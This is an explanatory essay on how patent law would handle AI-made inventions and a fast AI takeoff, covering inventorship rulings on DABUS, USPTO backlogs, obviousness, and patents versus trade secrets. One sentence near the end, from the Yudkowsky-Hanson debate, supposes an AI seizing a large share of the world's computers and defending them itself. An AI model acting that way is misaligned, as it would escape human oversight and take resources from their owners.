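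A patentable invention must be new, useful and not obvious to a skilled person who knows the prior art. The application must also explain it well enough for that person to make and use it, which limits how much an AI could claim from a single discovery. The drug company Amgen claimed every antibody that lowered cholesterol by blocking a particular protein in a particular way. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled the claims invalid because Amgen had described only 26 such antibodies and left others to find the rest by trial and error. By the same reasoning, an AI that invented an excellent battery could not claim every other battery that performed as well.

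People who say that AI could outcompete the patent office may mean that it would invent faster than examiners can read applications, or that it would make the examiners' standards unworkable, because it is hard to judge what is obvious when machines can invent almost anything. Either problem would also hurt the AI's owner, who needs the office to grant patents and the courts to enforce them.

### Who owns an AI's inventions

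The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tested whether an AI could legally be an inventor. He applied in many countries for patents on a food container and a flashing light, and named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. The Congressional Research Service (2024) reports that Thaler said DABUS had conceived both inventions without human help. The US Patent and Trademark Office treated the applications as incomplete because they named no human inventor. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 that an inventor must be human.

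The European Patent Office's board of appeal had reached the same conclusion in 2021, and the UK Supreme Court did so in 2023. The British judges added that owning the machine did not entitle Thaler to patents on its inventions. Singh, Sareen and Joshi write in *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (2026) that India also requires a human inventor. South Africa did grant Thaler a patent, but its patent office doesn't check whether inventions are new.

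These rulings matter less to companies than they might seem. Thaler insisted that no person had invented anything, so the courts did not have to decide what happens when a person invents with an AI's help. A company can name an employee as the inventor, and employment contracts usually give the company the rights. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains that using AI does not by itself make an invention unpatentable.

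How much the employee must contribute is less clear. In 2024 the USPTO told examiners to check whether a person had contributed significantly to each part of an AI-assisted invention, but it withdrew that advice in November 2025. Its *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) treats AI as a tool like laboratory equipment and applies the traditional test of conception. The inventor must have formed in their own mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", not just a general goal or research plan.

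Suppose an engineer asks an AI for a battery with twice the usual capacity and gets back a complete design. On a strict reading, the engineer conceived nothing, because the AI supplied the solution. But the US patent office presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors, and according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026), examiners will not question this unless the application lists an AI. The engineer's application would therefore probably pass. Some lawyers also read the new rules generously, and Mondaq's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance on Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions* suggests that recognising a valuable AI output and pursuing it may now be enough to make someone an inventor.

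The patent could still be struck down later, because the guidance binds examiners but not judges. A competitor accused of copying the battery could demand records of the engineer's conversation with the AI and argue that the engineer invented nothing. Crowell & Moring's *Who Invented That?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the federal appeals court for patent cases confirmed that a patent naming the wrong inventors is invalid unless the owner can correct the list. If the AI did all the inventing, the owner couldn't correct it, because there would be no human inventor to name. Filing first in a country that accepts AI inventors wouldn't help, since the USPTO won't honour the earlier filing date of a foreign application that names only an AI as inventor.

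The need to name human inventors would hardly slow down a company with millions of AI inventors if courts decided that understanding and choosing an AI's design is enough to count as inventing it. If an engineer could study and properly understand one invention a day, a thousand engineers could cover about 220,000 a year. The USPTO granted about 365,000 patents in total in the 2024 fiscal year. But if courts decided that understanding and choosing a design is not enough, most of the company's patents could be worthless even though the USPTO had granted them.

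### A wait of more than two years

John Squires, the head of the USPTO, told Congress that in February 2026 applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for an examiner's first reply and 27.9 months for a final decision (Squires, 2026, in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*). According to the USPTO's *Patents data at a glance*, the usual measure leaves out applicants who ask for another round after a rejection, so many wait longer. In Europe, getting a patent usually takes three to five years.

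The table shows what would typically happen to a US application that a company filed on the first day of a three-month takeoff.

| Time after filing | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 months | The takeoff ends |
| 12 months | Last chance to file in most other countries with the same priority date |
| 18 months | The office publishes the application |
| 22 months | The examiner replies for the first time |
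| 28 months | The office grants or refuses the patent |
| 20 years | The patent expires |

A company generally can't sue anyone for infringement before it has the patent, so new applications would give it almost no power over competitors during a takeoff of weeks or months. They could matter a great deal afterwards, when the company might hold rights to thousands of products just reaching the market. It could pay extra for a fast track, in which the USPTO aims to decide within a year, but in 2025 the office capped these requests at 20,000 a year.

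Patent examiners have fallen behind, and the number of applications waiting for a first reply reached about 838,000 in January 2025. USPTO (2026) announced that this had fallen to about 777,000 by April 2026, and that for the first time in nearly a decade examiners were answering more applications than the office received. By August the number was about 756,000, according to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* (November 2026). But the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025. Squires had told Congress to expect longer waits for a while, because examiners were clearing the oldest applications first, which raises the average.

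GAO doubts that the patent office can reach its goal of fewer than 599,000 waiting applications before 2031 unless it keeps more of its examiners. The share of examiners leaving each year rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025. The office has asked examiners to review more applications and has cut their training, which examiners told GAO could drive more of them away and make their work worse.

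A single company could easily overwhelm the US Patent and Trademark Office, which handles roughly half a million new applications a year. If a company's AI wrote a million applications during a takeoff, the queue would grow to about 1.76 million, or three and a half years of work. The basic fees for a large company are about $2,000 per application, so a million would cost about $2 billion, which the leading AI developers could afford. But the company's applications would join the same queue, so it would lengthen its own wait as well as everyone else's.

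### Examiners with AI

Much faster examiners could eliminate most of the wait for a patent, whereas faster reviewers could not do the same for a drug trial. GAO counted 8,944 examiners and about 527,000 new applications in fiscal year 2024, which leaves about 30 working hours for each application. Almost all of the 22 months before the first reply is time in the queue. An AI that did most of the reading could make the wait much shorter, if the patent office trusted it and the law allowed it.

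The USPTO has used AI to sort applications and search for similar documents since 2021, and it added a second search tool in 2022. Since July 2025, examiners have had to use its AI search tools on every application. *USPTO looks to AI agents to ease examiner workloads* (Graham, 2026) reports that Barry Schindler, the acting commissioner for patents, said in October 2026 that giving examiners AI agents could shorten review to one year. That would be a big improvement, but a year is still four times as long as a three-month takeoff.

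In a pilot that started in October 2025, the patent office offered applicants an AI-generated list of up to ten relevant documents before examination. By mid-April 2026 it had received only 169 requests for 3,200 places, although it had dropped the $450 fee in March, which suggests that many applicants didn't expect much from the list. IPWatchdog quotes a patent attorney who found three of the ten documents barely relevant and the other seven useless. One attorney's complaint is weak evidence about AI search tools in general, and the office's tools are probably much less capable than the best AI models of late 2026.

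AI has done better with the office's trademark applications. It sorts new ones into categories immediately, which used to take several months, though people still check the results. According to IPWatchdog, AI does better here because a category is easy to check, whereas a good search for prior art requires judging which old ideas a skilled person would have combined.

### AI-written applications

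Applicants have AI too, and the clearest signs of how they use it come from Australia. Inventors there can file a cheap provisional application, which secures a priority date for 12 months while they decide whether to file a full one. Examiners don't assess it, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the invention. IP Australia's *Provisional patents and early-stage innovation* (2026) reports that these filings rose from 4,343 in 2024 to 6,867 in 2025. About 52% of applicants filed without a patent attorney, up from 27% the year before, and 63% had never filed for a patent.

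In the first ten months of 2025, people without an attorney filed 2,563 provisional patent applications in Australia, compared with an average of 934 in the same months of the previous five years, according to Patentology's *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated ‘Slopplications’?* (2025). One person filed 48. IP Australia, the country's patent office, says the increase is consistent with AI making applications cheaper to write. The patent attorney writing for Patentology is more certain, and can't think of any other plausible explanation. In South Africa, inventors used to file 40 to 50 provisional applications a month on their own, but they filed 205 in January 2026, according to Davies's *The Rise of the DIY Patent* (2026).

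Very little of this has reached examiners. In an earlier study, Patentology found that more than 90% of provisional applications by people without an attorney were never followed by full applications. Patentology (2026) reports that full applications in Australia fell by 0.4% in 2025. New applications in the United States rose by only 2% in the 2025 fiscal year. People who filed provisional applications in 2025 had up to a year to file full ones, so a larger increase could still come.

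A large company with good lawyers could cause much more trouble than amateurs can. Patentology warns that such companies could use AI to write patent thickets, which are large numbers of overlapping claims around one invention that competitors can't easily get past. The Japanese company SoftBank may already have shown how fast this can happen. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, counts patent families, each of which groups the applications filed in different countries for one invention. SoftBank had 2,985 generative AI families by the end of 2025, more than anyone else, and filed virtually all of them in 2023. Google's parent, Alphabet, had 1,083, filed over twelve years. Patentology cites a report that AI probably helped SoftBank write its applications, but these counts don't measure the quality of the patents.

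### If machines make everything obvious

Ryan Abbott, a law professor who led the legal campaign for DABUS, argued in *Everything Is Obvious* (2019) that AI could eventually make patents impossible to get. Examiners reject an invention if it would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and they assume that this person has the field's usual tools. Once researchers routinely use AI that can invent, the person of ordinary skill is someone with an inventive AI. Later it may make more sense to ask what the AI would find obvious by itself. More inventions would become obvious as the AI improved, and almost everything would be obvious to a superintelligent AI.

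This would hurt an owner who wanted to control technology through patents, but a company that is far ahead has some protection because obviousness is judged by "ordinary" skill in the field. If only one company has an AI that can design a certain battery, the design isn't obvious to anyone using the field's usual tools. The same design could become unpatentable a few months later, when everyone can rent an equally good AI. Patents would therefore be stronger the further one system is ahead of the others, so they could prolong a lead but would do little to create one.

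Examiners and judges also have to decide what was obvious when the inventor filed the application, not when they review it. After a fast takeoff, a judge might have to work out what an ordinary AI could have done in a particular month several years earlier. If somebody had kept a copy of a typical model from that month, the two sides might be able to test this by giving it the same problem and the same prior art and seeing how often it came up with the invention. Judges have never been able to run such a test with human inventors.

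AI can also prevent patents by adding to the prior art, because an invention already described in public is no longer new. All Prior Art, a project by the artist and engineer Alexander Reben, recombined text from existing patents to publish millions of descriptions of possible inventions. Most are close to nonsense, and a description counts against a later patent only if a skilled person could use it to make the invention. In 2024 the USPTO asked the public whether text that no person had written or read should count as prior art.

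A company a few months behind the leader could use a good AI to publish thousands of workable designs that it had no plans to build, just to stop the leader from patenting them. It would only need to reach the ordinary inventions first, not match the leader's best ones. Governments and universities could do the same for far less than it would cost to fight the patents in court.

### Mathematics and software

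AI's most impressive discoveries so far are mathematical results, which nobody can patent. US law excludes laws of nature and abstract ideas, including mathematical formulas, from patents. European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". OpenAI therefore cannot patent its proof of how fast a Fourier transform can be computed.

A use of mathematics is sometimes patentable. In 1972 the US Supreme Court refused a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in practice have covered the formula itself. In 1981 it allowed a patent on a process for moulding rubber in which a computer used a well-known equation to decide when to open the press. By this logic, a faster Fourier transform is not patentable, but a medical scanner that uses it to produce sharper images might be.

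Software that learns is harder to patent. Quinn Emanuel's *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions* describes *Recentive v. Fox*, a 2025 case in which an appeals court rejected patents on using machine learning to plan television broadcasts and schedule live events. The court rejected them because they applied ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data without improving the machine learning itself. The USPTO later issued guidance in some tension with the ruling, telling its examiners to be more welcoming to AI inventions that make a concrete technical improvement.

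This leaves patents weakest in software, where AI can invent fastest, and stronger for drugs and batteries, which take years to test.

### Courts and governments

A patent owner has to discover that someone is copying the invention and then sue. An American patent case that goes to trial usually takes two years or more. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2006, an owner who wins doesn't automatically get a court order to stop the copying, and may have to accept money instead. Even a company that won every case might have to let competitors keep using its inventions for a fee.

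Competitors can also attack the patent. In 2011, Congress created a cheaper way to do this, in which USPTO judges reconsider a granted patent. Stewart (2026), in *IP at a Crossroads*, argues that this became the favourite way to attack the strongest patents and could put heavy pressure on their owners, because challenging a patent often costs much less than defending one. As acting head of the office in 2025, Stewart made these challenges harder to bring. The number of challenges fell sharply at the end of that year, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*.

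That helps anyone with a lot of patents. In the 2025 fiscal year, the office received about 1,400 challenges. If one company held 100,000 patents, competitors would need about 70 years at that rate to challenge each one once. The company couldn't take all 100,000 to court either, since American courts get only a few thousand patent cases a year. But it wouldn't need to, because many competitors would rather pay for a licence than find out which patents were valid.

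The rules can change back just as quickly. Stewart complains that they now depend heavily on who is president, and wants Congress to settle them by law. If a company used patents to control large parts of the economy, any government would have a strong reason to make patents easier to challenge.

Governments can also override patents. The US government and its contractors may use any patented invention without asking, and the owner can only sue for reasonable payment. International trade rules let countries grant a compulsory licence, which allows someone else to make a patented product without the owner's consent. Countries normally have to try to negotiate with the owner first, but they can skip that in an emergency. The threat of an override is often enough to get a lower price. In 2001, after the anthrax letter attacks, the US health secretary threatened to buy cheap copies of the antibiotic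 Cipro, and its maker, Bayer, cut the price to the government by almost half.

If publishing an invention could harm national security, the USPTO can withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Several thousand such orders are in force. An AI's most powerful inventions would be obvious candidates, and an order would stop the AI's owner from publishing them or patenting them abroad. Patent applications also show the government what a company can do, so a company that wanted to hide a takeoff would have reason not to file them.

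### Patents or secrets

A company can instead keep an invention as a trade secret. A trade secret needs no application and never expires, and the law punishes people who steal it or break a promise to keep it. The law doesn't protect against a competitor who has the same idea independently or who buys the product and takes it apart. Hanson's UberTool planned to protect all but its minor inventions this way.

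Real AI companies seem to think much the same way. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, according to WIPO, which thinks the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed. The filings cover product features, such as ways to edit text or generate images, and not the basic design of its models. Applications stay confidential for 18 months, so OpenAI may have had more than WIPO could count, but probably not enough to match Alphabet.

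Yudkowsky pointed out in his debate with Hanson that any number of people can use a good design at once unless patents prevent it. Keeping a design exclusive therefore depends on courts, whereas an AI that took over a large share of the world's computers could defend them against other AIs by itself.

To see how a company might choose, suppose its AI makes two inventions in the same week, and its rivals are six months behind on both. One is a better way to train AI models. It saves the company $100 million a month compared with rivals without it, but something better will replace it after a year. The other is a battery material that will take five years to bring to market and will then earn an extra $20 million a month for as long as nobody else can sell it.

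If the company keeps the training method secret, it is ahead for six months and gains $600 million. A patent would add nothing, because the patent office would grant it after about 28 months, when the method had been out of date for 16. Even if the patent came sooner, the company would struggle to prove what a rival was doing inside the rival's data centre.

If the company keeps the battery material secret, its rivals find it six months later and reach the market six months after the company does, so secrecy gains it only $120 million. If it files for a patent immediately, it has 15 years of protection left when sales begin, worth $3.6 billion. If the patent has only a one-in-three chance of surviving in court, its expected value is $1.2 billion, ten times that of secrecy. This estimate ignores interest and assumes that nobody finds a better material for 20 years, which is a strong assumption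 during an intelligence explosion. But even if something better came along two years after the launch, the patent would bring in $480 million, or $160 million after allowing for the risk in court, which is still more than secrecy would.

Secrecy is also risky because a rival who makes the same invention six months later can patent it, and may then be able to stop the original inventor from using it. American law protects a company that was already using the invention commercially, but only if it started at least a year before the rival filed, so a six-month lead is too short.

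The company could avoid much of this dilemma by also filing an application for the training method while keeping the method secret. The patent office normally wouldn't publish the application for 18 months. Shortly before then, the company could withdraw it if the method was still worth hiding, or let the office publish it to keep rivals from patenting the method later. If the takeoff lasted three months, it would have ended more than a year before the company had to choose.
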